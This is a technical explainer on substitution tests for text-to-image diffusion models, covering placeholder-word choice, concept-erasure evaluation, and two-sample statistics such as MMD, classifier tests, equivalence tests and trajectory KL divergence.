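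Averaging two words' vectors doesn't cancel their meanings either. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the midpoint between the encoded prompts for two random nouns, and made ten images for each of 116 pairs. For 62 percent of the pairs, at least two of the ten images showed both concepts at once, such as a calf in a cave. An end-of-text token's vector is another possible placeholder, but it can carry the meaning of the prompt before it.

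### A model that knows only that it's a dog

Suppose three models differ only in how they respond to "Clumber spaniel", the name of a heavy white gun dog. The first has learned only that the breed is a dog, so it draws the same mix of dogs as it does for "dog". The second knows the breed well. The third responds to the name as it would to "object". The numbers here are invented.

| Prompt word | Clumber spaniel | Border collie | Other dog | No dog |
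|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object", all models | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| "dog", all models | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Border collie", all models | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| "Clumber spaniel", knows the breed | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Clumber spaniel", knows it's a dog | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0 |
| "Clumber spaniel", knows nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The total variation distances between the breed's name and each placeholder are as follows.

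| Model | Against "object" | Against "dog" | Against "Border collie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the breed | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Knows it's a dog | 0.98 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Knows nothing | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

When the placeholder is "object", the model that knows only the category passes with the same score as the model that knows the breed, but it fails completely when the placeholder is "dog". Both results are correct, because the model knows that a "Clumber spaniel" is a dog but not what distinguishes the breed from other dogs.

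The bottom row shows that a stricter placeholder is not always better. The model that knows nothing about the name scores highest against "dog", because its pictures contain hardly any dogs. A large difference from a well-known word can therefore come entirely from the model's knowledge of that word. "Border collie" is an even worse placeholder, since all three models pass comfortably. Only "object" and "dog" together separate the three models, and a model that knows the breed differs from both.

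A real test of the Clumber spaniel would need "spaniel" as the placeholder, rather than "dog", to isolate what "Clumber" contributes. A model trained without the word "Clumber" could still draw a spaniel from the rest of the name, so its images would differ from those for "dog".

### Default images

In the example, a meaningless name gave the same pictures as "object", but real models can behave more strangely. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Midjourney, a commercial image generator, sometimes returns nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts containing terms it doesn't recognise. The paper calls these pictures default images.

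They first wrote 130 short prompts that a user might type but that Midjourney was unlikely to know, including invented names, garbled words such as "tractoajrte", web addresses, abbreviations, and Finnish and Tagalog words. They checked each prompt in a search tool covering 5.8 billion captioned images, looking for terms that were rare or absent. They then ran each prompt once in version 6.1 with a fixed random seed, which gave 520 images, and two of them sorted the results by eye. They found ten recurring pictures, including one they named "Lady-Birdhead", which shows a woman with a bird in place of a hat.

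In smaller follow-up experiments, running the same prompt with a new seed produced a different default image with some of the same motifs. Asking for cubism or oil paint changed the style but kept the motif. In longer prompts, the words that Midjourney recognised determined the image, and the default images disappeared.

To find out whether this happens in ordinary use, Simonen and colleagues collected prompts and images from four of Midjourney's Discord channels and kept the prompts of up to 25 characters. That left 189,432 prompts and 757,728 images from July 2022 to March 2025. They grouped images whose CLIP vectors were very close together, then discarded any group in which one word appeared in at least half of the prompts, or in which the prompts were similar in meaning. After this, 4,715 groups remained, containing 36,243 images, a little under 5 percent of the total. Half of the groups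 had five images or fewer.

Simonen and colleagues warn against treating the 5 percent as an estimate of how common default images are on Midjourney. The figure covers only short prompts and depends on cut-offs that they chose after trying more than 100 ways of grouping the images. None of the ten pictures from the first study turned up in the larger collection, which they attribute to the seeds being fixed in the first study and mostly random in the second. If so, some of the striking similarity between images in the first study probably came from their shared starting noise. An unknown word seems to produce one of several recurring motifs, such as portraits, birds and floating towns, and the seed helps to determine which one appears. The generic collisions that Saxon and Wang found in Hebrew look like a similar effect.

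An unknown word is therefore a less neutral placeholder than it sounds. In their user survey, Simonen and colleagues replaced "raven" with "Greagoft" in a prompt for a woman in a white dress with a black raven on her head. The picture changed only slightly and still looked as though a raven might be there. The 48 participants, who saw the original wording, gave it an average satisfaction score of 4.9 out of 7, while a picture made from a different, unaltered prompt got 4.6. If this had been a substitution test, the result would have suggested that Midjourney doesn't know what a raven is. More likely, the rest of the prompt led Midjourney to draw a bird, perhaps helped by its tendency to put birds on women's heads.

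This is a single picture, and replacing "leaves and flowers" in another prompt had a much more noticeable effect. Midjourney is also a closed product that may rewrite prompts before they reach the image model, so the default images could come partly from the service. Studies of nonsense words in other models avoid some of these problems.

### Nonsense words with stable meanings

Daras and Dimakis (2022) reported in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2* that the gibberish phrase "Apoploe vesrreaitais" often made DALL-E 2 draw birds. They suggested that the model had developed a hidden vocabulary. *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words* (2022) said this description might be misleading and pointed to the way models split words into pieces.

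The best evidence for choosing a placeholder comes from *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026). Fraser tested 354 strings on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 16 images each, and used CLIP vectors to find the most similar image to each one among the other 5,663. A string's score is the share of its images whose most similar image came from the same string. If the string had no influence on the picture, the expected score would be 15/5,663, or about 0.003.

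| Kind of string | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words (such as "mushroom") | 4 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Nonsense built from suggestive English sounds | 200 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Random pronounceable nonsense | 100 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Random consonants | 50 | 0.14 | 0 |

Even the random consonants scored about fifty times chance on average, although at least half of them scored zero. Three of the invented words scored perfectly, though Fraser could find no meaning for them. "Snudgeoid" produced humanoid robots, "crashax" produced off-road buggies, and "broomix" produced characters in the style of a Franco-Belgian comic, presumably because of Asterix and Obelix.

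Fraser attributes these results to sound symbolism, the tendency for certain sounds to suggest certain meanings. Other evidence for this in image models is mixed. In *Kiki or Bouba?*, Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023) tested CLIP and Stable Diffusion for the human habit of matching "kiki" with spiky shapes and "bouba" with round ones, and found strong signs of sound symbolism in both. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found no such effect in two other models, and its result for CLIP depended on the test method. Familiar spelling is a simpler explanation for much of Fraser's result, since "crashax" contains "crash" and "broomix" contains "broom".

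When choosing a placeholder, the explanation matters less than the fact that you can't tell by looking at a string whether it is blank. Two of Fraser's randomly generated strings also had perfect scores, and both turned out to refer to real things. Gopis are milkmaids in Hindu tradition, and Coxen's fig parrot is an Australian bird. The string "wtxmtb" had a perfect score too. Fraser attributes this to a coincidence in how the encoder splits the letters, which may be right, but "wtxmtb" would still be a bad placeholder.

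A low score also doesn't prove that a string is blank. A string that produced the same default images as many other strings would score close to zero, because its images' nearest neighbours would often come from those other strings. Fraser's study covers one old model and measures similarity with CLIP, so the scores may not transfer to newer generators.

### Evidence from erasure targets

The most systematic comparison of replacement words comes from research on concept erasure. Bui and colleagues took one concept from each of five groups (dogs, vehicles, instruments, buildings and equipment) and erased it seven times, using a different target each time: a synonym, two closely related concepts, the general category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt. After each erasure, they repeated the classifier check on all 25 of their concepts.

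Synonyms did the least damage to other concepts, but they also erased the least. Unrelated words did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Apart from synonyms, close relatives preserved other concepts best, such as "Clumber spaniel" for "English springer" or "moving van" for "garbage truck". The general category worked less well than expected. Mapping "English springer" to "dog" still harmed related breeds, and mapping "garbage truck" to "truck" erased it slightly less well than other targets did.

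*SELECT* reports a similar pattern in a controlled test of five kinds of target on ten concepts. Targets that overlapped with the concept suppressed it least, distant targets caused the most damage elsewhere, and siblings gave the best balance. Erasure also varied by concept. With one erasure method and the empty prompt as the target, the classifier still detected a cat in 85 percent of the images for "cat" after erasure, but a corgi in only 17.5 percent of those for "corgi".

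These experiments test what to map a concept to when editing a model, so most of the advice doesn't apply to choosing a baseline for comparison. Close relatives make good targets because they require only a small change to the weights, but a substitution test doesn't change the weights, and close relatives make poor baselines, as the "Border collie" column showed. An unrelated phrase like "school bus" causes similar side effects to an empty prompt when used as a target, but it isn't as neutral a baseline because it still produces pictures of school buses.

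The warning about synonyms does apply here, and Bui and colleagues' checks on the unedited model support it directly. The classifier's top label was "garbage truck" for 83.2 percent of the images made from that name and for 87.5 percent of those made from "trash truck". Someone who used "trash truck" as the placeholder and counted garbage trucks would see no drop and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know what a garbage truck is.

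For an edited model, the placeholders should include the target the editor chose, because the edit was meant to make the model's images match that target. They should also include others, because the target may be a synonym for the original concept. If the editor mapped "garbage truck" to "trash truck", a perfect match would be a sign that the model still draws garbage trucks and the edit failed.

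### A procedure

Since no placeholder is completely neutral, a tester should use several at each level of generality. For "Clumber spaniel", these might be 19 nonsense words, a few generic nouns ("object", "thing", "item") and a few terms for the category ("dog", "pet dog", "canine"). The nonsense words should look like English, because a real but unfamiliar name also has familiar pieces ("Clumber" contains "lumber"). The tester should look them up before generating any images, to catch any that are already in use, like "coxen". The tester shouldn't discard words afterwards because their pictures look too distinctive, since that would hide variation the test needs to measure.

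The real words should also fit the prompts. *SELECT* scores this with a language model's perplexity, a measure of how surprising the model finds a text. In the notation used here, and leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{CoS}(u,w)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r\in R}\frac{\mathrm{PPL}(r_w)}{\mathrm{PPL}(r_u)}$$

A score well below 1 means the placeholder makes the prompts read less naturally, which could change the pictures for reasons unrelated to the concept.

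Next, the tester generates the same number of images for every word, with the same templates and settings, and measures the distances between placeholders and from each placeholder to the concept word. The distances between placeholders at the same level provide a noise floor, which is the amount of change to expect from a swap that shouldn't matter. Including distances across levels would make the floor far too high. For example, "object" and "dog" give very different pictures because the model knows what dogs are.

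For the nonsense words, the comparison can be made fairly exact. Let $S$ contain the concept word and the $m$ nonsense words, and give each member $v$ its average distance from the others:

$$A(v)=\frac1m\sum_{v'\in S,\;v'\neq v} D\big(p_\theta(x\mid r_v),\,p_\theta(x\mid r_{v'})\big)$$

If the concept word is just another nonsense word to the model, it is no more likely than the others to have the highest average. With 19 nonsense words, it would rank first by chance about one time in 20. This figure is approximate because it assumes that the invented words resemble real unknown words.

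With only three generic nouns, the test needs a rougher rule. The concept word should differ from each of them by clearly more than they differ from one another, and the same rule applies to the category terms. Suppose that "Clumber spaniel" has a higher average than any of the nonsense words. It is at least 0.90 from each generic noun, while those nouns are at most 0.20 apart. It is about 0.12 from each category term, while those terms are up to 0.15 apart. With these prompts and settings, then, the model distinguishes "Clumber spaniel" from nonsense and from an unspecified object, but the test found no evidence that it distinguishes the breed from dogs in general.

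## Measuring the difference between two sets of images

The distances between "Clumber spaniel" and its placeholders were invented numbers. In a real test, we have only a set of images from each prompt and must decide whether the same distribution could have produced both, which statisticians call a two-sample problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of Text-to-image Diffusion Models against Real-world Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with Stable Diffusion. It measures how much each word in a prompt matters by comparing images from the full prompt with images from the same prompt without that word. The paper is about typing errors, but its measurement is a substitution test in which the placeholder is blank.

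### From prompts to a verdict

The tester fixes the sampler settings, then generates $n$ images for the concept word and $n$ for the placeholder, with a new random seed for every image. A feature extractor turns each image into something easier to compare, such as a label or a vector. The tester then computes a statistic $T$, which should increase as the two sets of features differ more.

Two batches of images from the same prompt also differ a little, so $T$ is rarely zero even when the word has no effect. A permutation test shows how large $T$ gets by chance. The tester pools all $2n$ images, deals them at random into two new sets of $n$, recomputes $T$, and repeats this $R$ times to get $T_1,\dots,T_R$. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, use this method to compare AI-generated art with human art, and calculate the p-value as

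$$p = \frac{1+\#\{r : T_r \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{R+1}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles give a value at least as large as the observed one, then $p = (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013$. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator counts the real split as one more shuffle, which keeps the rate of false alarms at or below the chosen level.

If the word has no effect, the labels "okapi" and "animal" are interchangeable, so the real split is no more likely than any other to give the largest $T$. This is true whatever features are used. As Mukherjee and Chang point out, a poor feature extractor makes the test more likely to miss a real difference but doesn't cause extra false alarms.

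When the tester uses several templates, they should shuffle only within each template. An image made from "a photo of one ___ in a forest" is interchangeable with other images from that template, but not with images from a beach template.

A p-value doesn't show how large the word's effect is. The 2025 paper *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* compares a language model's answers to an original and an altered prompt in the same way, and it reports the observed statistic as an effect size alongside the p-value. Reporting both suits the substitution test too.

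Mukherjee and Chang often detected a difference with 5 to 10 images per set, but their sets differed a great deal, for example by showing different handwritten digits. Detecting a faint trace of an erased concept would take far more images.

### Same-seed pairs

A quick but limited check is to give both prompts the same seeds and see how much each picture changes. This shows whether the model is sensitive to the wording at all. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) used shared seeds so that human raters could compare two models' versions of the same picture.

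Same-seed comparisons don't measure the distance between the two prompts' output distributions. Suppose a model draws a horse facing left for half the seeds and right for the other half, and changing "a" to "the" in the prompt reverses the horse's direction for every seed. Every same-seed pair of images would differ, but both prompts would produce left-facing and right-facing horses equally often, so the two distributions could be identical.

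Same-seed pairs can still provide an upper limit. The Fréchet distance between two distributions, in its general form, considers every possible way of pairing images from one with images from the other, and takes the pairing with the smallest average squared difference. Sharing seeds is one such pairing. If $x_w(z)$ and $x_u(z)$ are the images that the two prompts produce from starting noise $z$, and $F$ is the feature extractor, then

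$$\mathrm{dist}_F^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_z\,\big\|F(x_w(z)) - F(x_u(z))\big\|^2$$

A small average change therefore shows that the distributions are close in those features, but a large one does not show that they are far apart. Similarly, if the two images get the same label for 97 percent of all seeds, the total variation distance between the two label distributions is at most 0.03. This bound is useless for raw pixels, because almost any change of wording alters some pixels in every picture.

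For the main test, separate seeds are better, since the simple permutation test assumes that the two sets are independent.

### Detection rates

The simplest statistic is the share of images in which a detector or classifier finds the concept. Abdel Magid and colleagues used two, Florence 2 and BLIP VQA, and recommend choosing a detector based on what it needs to find and in how much detail.

Suppose the detector finds a fraction $t$ of the real okapis and wrongly reports an okapi in a fraction $f$ of the other images. If the true rates are $p_w$ and $p_u$, the measured rates are $tp_w + f(1-p_w)$ and $tp_u + f(1-p_u)$, and their difference is

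$$(t-f)\,(p_w - p_u)$$

With $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, a true difference of 0.79 shrinks to 0.67. Random errors of this kind make the word's effect look smaller than it is. But the formula assumes the same error rates for both prompts. If the detector mistakes horse-like animals for okapis, and one prompt produces more horse-like animals, the results could show a difference in okapis where none exists.

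A detection rate also measures only what the tester thought to look for. For example, an okapi detector would miss the horse-like animals that an edited model generates. Finding unexpected effects requires a statistic that compares the images as a whole.

### The Fréchet distance

The Fréchet Inception distance is the best-known statistic of this kind. It uses vectors of 2,048 numbers from Inception-v3, an image classifier. The general Fréchet distance is hard to compute, so the standard version treats each set of vectors as a normal distribution, with means $\mu_w, \mu_u$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_w, \Sigma_u$:

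$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_w-\mu_u\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_w+\Sigma_u-2(\Sigma_w\Sigma_u)^{1/2}\big)$$

Jayasumana and colleagues showed that the formula can fail badly when this assumption is false. They compared a normal distribution with a mixture of four clusters, which they moved gradually apart while keeping the overall mean and covariance the same. The formula gave zero throughout, even though the mixture looked less and less like the normal distribution. Real Inception vectors also fall into clusters, and they failed three standard tests of normality.

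Sample size is another problem. A covariance matrix of this size has about two million separate entries, too many to estimate accurately from 500 images, and the resulting bias varies from model to model. A permutation test would still control false alarms, but the statistic would be noisy.

The Fréchet Inception distance can also rank models differently from human raters. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the image model Muse with a version they had stopped early to make its pictures worse. Raters preferred the full model's picture 92.5 percent of the time, yet the degraded version had the better distance (18.4 against 21.4, where lower is better).

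### Maximum mean discrepancy

Jayasumana and colleagues propose an alternative that replaces both the features and the formula. It takes image vectors from CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, whereas Inception was trained on about a million images in 1,000 classes. It then compares the two sets of vectors using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues developed MMD to test whether two samples come from the same distribution, in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2012).

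MMD needs a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two vectors are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the vectors for the concept word and $b_1,\dots,b_n$ those for the placeholder. The usual unbiased estimate is

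$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}{}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(a_i,a_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(b_i,b_j) - \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(a_i,b_j)$$

The estimate is the average similarity within one set, plus the average similarity within the other, minus twice the average similarity between them. Suppose the okapi pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to each other, the animal pictures 0.40, and okapi–animal pairs 0.35. The estimate is then $0.80+0.40-0.70=0.50$. Two large batches of animal pictures would give about $0.40+0.40-0.80=0$. The within-set terms are essential because the animal pictures have an average similarity of only 0.40 even to each other, so the between-set value of 0.35 is not strong evidence of a difference on its own. Saxon and Wang's distinctiveness score has only the between-set term.

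With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions of vectors are identical, though the estimate can be slightly negative by chance. Some other kernels lack this property, including cosine similarity, which Gao and colleagues used. Cosine similarity reduces MMD to a comparison of the two average vectors, after scaling all vectors to the same length. This version would miss the effect of a word that changed how varied the pictures were but left the average vector the same.

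MMD is now commonly calculated from CLIP features with a Gaussian kernel. *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls this combination the modern standard for judging the quality of generated images, and uses 2,000 samples for each calculation. But it also reports that its method scored worse for increasing variety, which was the method's purpose. A large MMD can come from a new kind of animal or from a wider range of poses, so a tester still has to look at the pictures.

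### Training a classifier to tell the sets apart

Fixed features may miss the difference that matters. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, study a test that learns its features from the images. The tester labels each image with the prompt that produced it, splits the images at random into training and held-out sets, trains a classifier on the training set, and measures its accuracy on the held-out set. If the word has no effect, the accuracy on $m$ held-out images is approximately normal with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4m)$. With 200 held-out images, an accuracy above about 56 percent would be significant at the 5 percent level.

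Accuracy also has a direct link to total variation distance. Let $A$ be the set of images that the classifier assigns to the concept word. When both prompts supply half of the images, the true accuracy $a$ is

$$a = \tfrac12\,p_w(A) + \tfrac12\big(1-p_u(A)\big) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_w(A)-p_u(A) = 2a-1$$

Total variation distance is the largest such difference, so it must be at least $2a-1$. A true accuracy of 60 percent implies a distance of at least 0.2. But the measured accuracy is only an estimate. If it is 60 percent on 200 held-out images, the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 54 percent, which guarantees a distance of only about 0.09.

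Mukherjee and Chang call it a paradox that their test separates AI art from human art when people are only about 58 percent accurate. By the same formula, a true accuracy of 58 percent on balanced sets would imply a total variation distance of at least 0.16, so the human judgments, like the test, would show that the distributions differ.

*Two-Sample Test Based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes that images used for training can't be used for testing, which is a drawback when samples are small. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60 percent has about an 89 percent chance of reaching significance on 200 held-out images, according to the power formula that Lopez-Paz and Oquab give. At 55 percent accuracy, the chance falls to about 41 percent.

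In their experiments, neither method was always better. The classifier, a small neural network, detected the difference between categories of research papers in essentially every trial, while MMD's success rate ranged from 88 to 100 percent. With images of facial expressions, both were close to perfect. The classifier's most confident predictions also show the tester where the sets differ. A tester who tries several statistics and reports the best should lower the significance threshold, for example from 0.05 to about 0.017 for three statistics.

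### When the test finds nothing

If a classifier beats chance, the distributions differ, up to the stated error rate. They may also differ when the classifier fails. The best possible classifier would have an accuracy of $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$, where TV is the total variation distance, but nobody knows whether a given classifier is close to the best, and the features may have discarded the relevant detail before the comparison. The test therefore gives a lower limit on the difference between the images but, by itself, no upper limit.

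Generating more images makes a two-sample test more reliable, but Gretton and colleagues show that without assumptions about the distributions, no such test can guarantee its performance at a fixed sample size, even if its errors vanish as the sample grows. So "no significant difference" can mean that the word has no effect on the images, or that the tester generated too few to detect one.

Equivalence testing addresses the sample-size part by reversing the burden of proof. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, start from the assumption that the distributions differ by at least a stated margin $\theta$, and look for evidence against it:

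$$H_0:\ \mathrm{MMD}(p_w,p_u)\ge\theta \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \mathrm{MMD}(p_w,p_u)<\theta$$

Their more reliable version rests on the triangle inequality. Write $\hat p_w$ and $\hat p_u$ for the two samples. Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(p_w,p_u)\le \mathrm{MMD}(p_w,\hat p_w)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat p_w,\hat p_u)+\mathrm{MMD}(\hat p_u,p_u)$$

The middle term is a non-negative version of the measured distance, and the outer terms are sampling error. Resampling each set many times with replacement gives a value $\eta$ that the total sampling error should exceed only 5 percent of the time. The tester declares the distributions equivalent if the measured distance plus $\eta$ is below $\theta$.

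Suppose the measured distance is 0.05, $\eta$ is 0.08 and the margin is 0.10. The distance and $\eta$ add up to 0.13, which is above the margin, so the tester can't declare equivalence. An ordinary test might well fail to find a difference too, because the sample is too small to settle the question. If a larger sample brought $\eta$ down to 0.03 with the distance still at 0.05, the sum would be 0.08, which is below the margin, and the distributions would count as equivalent.

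Liu and Gandy tried this on images of the handwritten digit 1, mixing a growing share of 3s into one of the sets. A simpler test based on a normal approximation led to false conclusions of equivalence too often, while the resampling version controlled its error rate.

Choosing the margin is the hard part. One of their suggestions is to use the smallest margin at which the test would have, say, an 80 percent chance of recognising two identical distributions. This is convenient, but it ties the margin to the sample size, so a tester with few images gets a wide margin, which makes the test easier to pass. For a substitution test, it makes more sense to fix the margin beforehand, using the noise floor between placeholders as a guide.

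### Rare images

Even a strict equivalence test can overlook a concept that appears only occasionally. Suppose an edited model's pictures for "okapi" match the original model's pictures for "animal", except that a small share $\varepsilon$ come from a distribution $q$ of okapi pictures. The mixture shifts the MMD in proportion to that share:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\big((1-\varepsilon)p_u+\varepsilon q,\;p_u\big)=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(q,p_u)\le 2\varepsilon^2$$

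The last step holds because the squared MMD can't exceed 2 with a Gaussian kernel. If one picture in 1,000 shows an okapi, the squared MMD is at most two millionths, far below the sampling noise in a test with a few hundred images. Mukherjee and Chang make a similar point about models that occasionally copy a training image, and recommend searching for individual copies as well as comparing distributions. The equivalent here is to run an okapi detector on every image and count the detections.

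If the detector finds nothing in $n$ independent images, the true detection rate could still be above zero. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate $p$ at which a result of zero would have a probability of only 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| Images with no detection | 95% upper limit on the rate | Chance of missing a concept shown once in 1,000 images |
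|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 98% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

These figures assume that the detector never misses an okapi. If it found only half of them, the upper limits would double, at least for small rates.

The number of images needed depends on the question. *Semantic Approach to Quantifying the Consistency of Diffusion Model Image Generation* (Bent, 2024) found that 20 images per prompt were enough to estimate the average similarity between a model's pictures to within 1 percent, but the table shows that 20 images give almost no information about rare pictures.

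### What the features leave out

Every feature extractor reflects its training. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (2023) describes earlier findings that patterns resembling ImageNet's classes strongly influence the Fréchet Inception distance, and says that researchers responded by switching to features from CLIP or DINOv2. But according to *M3-Score* (2026), CLIP lacks the specialised knowledge needed to judge anatomy and disease in medical images. Similarly, an extractor that responds mainly to what a picture shows may miss a difference in painting style that lies in the brushwork.

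Comparing images with CLIP features carries a particular risk for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the model's text encoder also comes from CLIP. If CLIP never learned to distinguish an okapi from a zebra, the generator may confuse the two, and the difference between their CLIP features may be too small to reveal the mistake. Repeating the test with DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions, reduces this risk.

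Mukherjee and Chang prove that if imperfect features change every kernel value by at most 0.01, the squared MMD changes by at most 0.04. That error is small when comparing whole styles of art, but in a test of erasure it could be as large as the effect being measured. By the formula above, a concept that appears in one picture in seven adds at most about 0.04 to the squared MMD.

Before relying on a result of no difference, the tester can measure how small a share of okapi pictures the test detects. One way, adapted from Liu and Gandy's digit experiment, is to replace 1 percent of a set of placeholder images with okapi pictures from the unedited model, then test that set against a fresh set of placeholder images. Repeating this at 2, 5 and 10 percent shows the share at which the test starts to detect okapis reliably. If the test misses them at 5 percent, a result of no difference can't rule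 out that 5 percent of the edited model's images show okapis.

### Prompt coverage

All these limits apply only to the prompts tested. Suppose 500 images come from 50 prompts, ten from each, and the detector finds no okapi. The upper limit of 0.6 percent then holds for the average over those 50 prompts, but not for prompts in general, because a few untested ones might produce an okapi every time. Even if the 50 were a random sample of the prompts that people use, the share of prompts that always produce one could be as high as 5.8 percent, by the same formula with $n=50$.

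Using 500 randomly chosen prompts with one image each would lower the limit for that wider population to 0.6 percent without changing the total number of images. But a random sample of ordinary requests would contain few prompts in Finnish and few that describe an okapi without naming it.

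## Following the difference through the denoising steps

Two prompts can produce the same finished pictures even though the model handles them differently along the way. Suppose an edited model starts every "okapi" picture as a striped animal, and its last steps turn the animal into an ordinary horse. If the results match the model's "horse" pictures in every respect, comparing finished images can't distinguish the two words, but comparing the half-finished latents easily would. Carter's standard for complete erasure allows no such difference at any step.

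The difference made by swapping the word can vanish by the last step. In a simple example, the latent is a single number and generation takes two steps, each adding random noise with variance 1. With the concept word, the first step also adds 1 and the second subtracts 1, while with the placeholder both steps add only noise. The latent's distribution differs between the two prompts after the first step but is the same after the second.

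### The divergence between two trajectories

Let $P_w$ and $P_u$ be the distributions of the whole sequence $x_T,\dots,x_0$ under the two prompts. A convenient way to compare them is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_w\|P_u)=\mathbb{E}_{P_w}\!\left[\ln\frac{P_w}{P_u}\right]$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

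A stochastic sampler draws each new latent from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_t^2$. The mean combines the current latent with the predicted noise, in proportions $A_t$ and $B_t$ that depend only on the sampler's settings:

$$\mu_t(x_t,C)=A_t\,x_t-B_t\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,C)$$

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting noise times the probabilities of all its steps. Both prompts start from the same noise distribution, so that factor cancels in the ratio. The logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum with one KL divergence per step. For two normal distributions with the same variance, the KL divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma_t^2$. Both means contain the same $A_t x_t$, which also cancels, leaving

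$$\mathrm{KL}(P_w\|P_u)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{B_t^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim P_w}\big\|\hat\epsilon(x_t,C_w)-\hat\epsilon(x_t,C_u)\big\|^2$$

In the two-step example, each step adds ½ to the divergence between the trajectories, for a total of 1, while the divergence between the finished numbers is 0.

*Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* derives the two-model version of this result, which explains why many erasure methods minimise the squared difference between noise predictions.

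The trajectory divergence also limits how much the finished images can differ. By the chain rule for KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_w\|P_u)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x_0)\,\|\,p_u(x_0)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x_0\sim p_w}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_w(\cdot\mid x_0)\,\|\,P_u(\cdot\mid x_0)\big)\Big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so the finished images diverge by no more than the trajectories do. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a limit on total variation distance:

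$$\mathrm{TV}\big(p_w(x_0),p_u(x_0)\big)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P_w\|P_u)}$$

A trajectory divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. This upper limit covers every feature of the pictures at once, and a two-sample test on the pictures can't give a limit of this kind.

In practice, the tester has to estimate the expected values from a limited number of runs. Those runs can miss a rare difference, just as a limited number of pictures can miss a rare okapi.

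The order of the two distributions also matters. Suppose an edited model draws an okapi in one picture in 100, and the original model, given the neutral prompt, draws one in a million. If we count only whether an okapi appears, the divergence is 0.082 with the edited model first but 0.010 with the original first. Putting the edited model first is better for revealing things that it does and the original doesn't.

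### When finished images can hide a difference

An ideal diffusion model could not behave like the two-step example. Training adds noise to every picture in the same way, whatever its caption, and an ideal stochastic sampler exactly reverses this process for each prompt. The path to any given finished picture therefore has the same distribution under both prompts. This makes the last term in the chain rule zero, so the divergence between the trajectories equals the divergence between the pictures.

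Real generators depart from the ideal because guidance exaggerates the effect of the prompt, samplers take a limited number of steps, and trained networks make errors. Erasure edits depart further, because they change the predictions for a prompt without fitting them to real pictures. Edited models are therefore the most likely to have a difference that does not show in the finished images.

### Deterministic samplers

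DDIM in its usual form adds no noise between steps, so $\sigma_t=0$ and the formula divides by zero. The starting noise then determines the entire trajectory. If the two prompts lead to even slightly different predictions from every starting point, no trajectory can occur under both, and the divergence is infinite however similar the pictures are. It would be infinite in the earlier example of the horse that turned round for every seed.

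One remedy is to run the same network with a stochastic sampler, although the limit applies only to that sampler's pictures. Another is to generate from both prompts with separate seeds, stop at a chosen step, and compare the latents using the two-sample tests described earlier. This works with any sampler that exposes its latents.

A simpler option is to drop the weights and use the average squared difference between predictions as a rough distance, as Liu and Soatto (2024) did in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*. They ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pairs of sentences, using ten steps and the same starting noise for both. At every latent on either trajectory, they measured how much the predictions for the two sentences differed. When they gave the model latents from a "Snow Leopard" run with the prompt "Bengal Tiger", it predicted pictures with stripes instead of spots.

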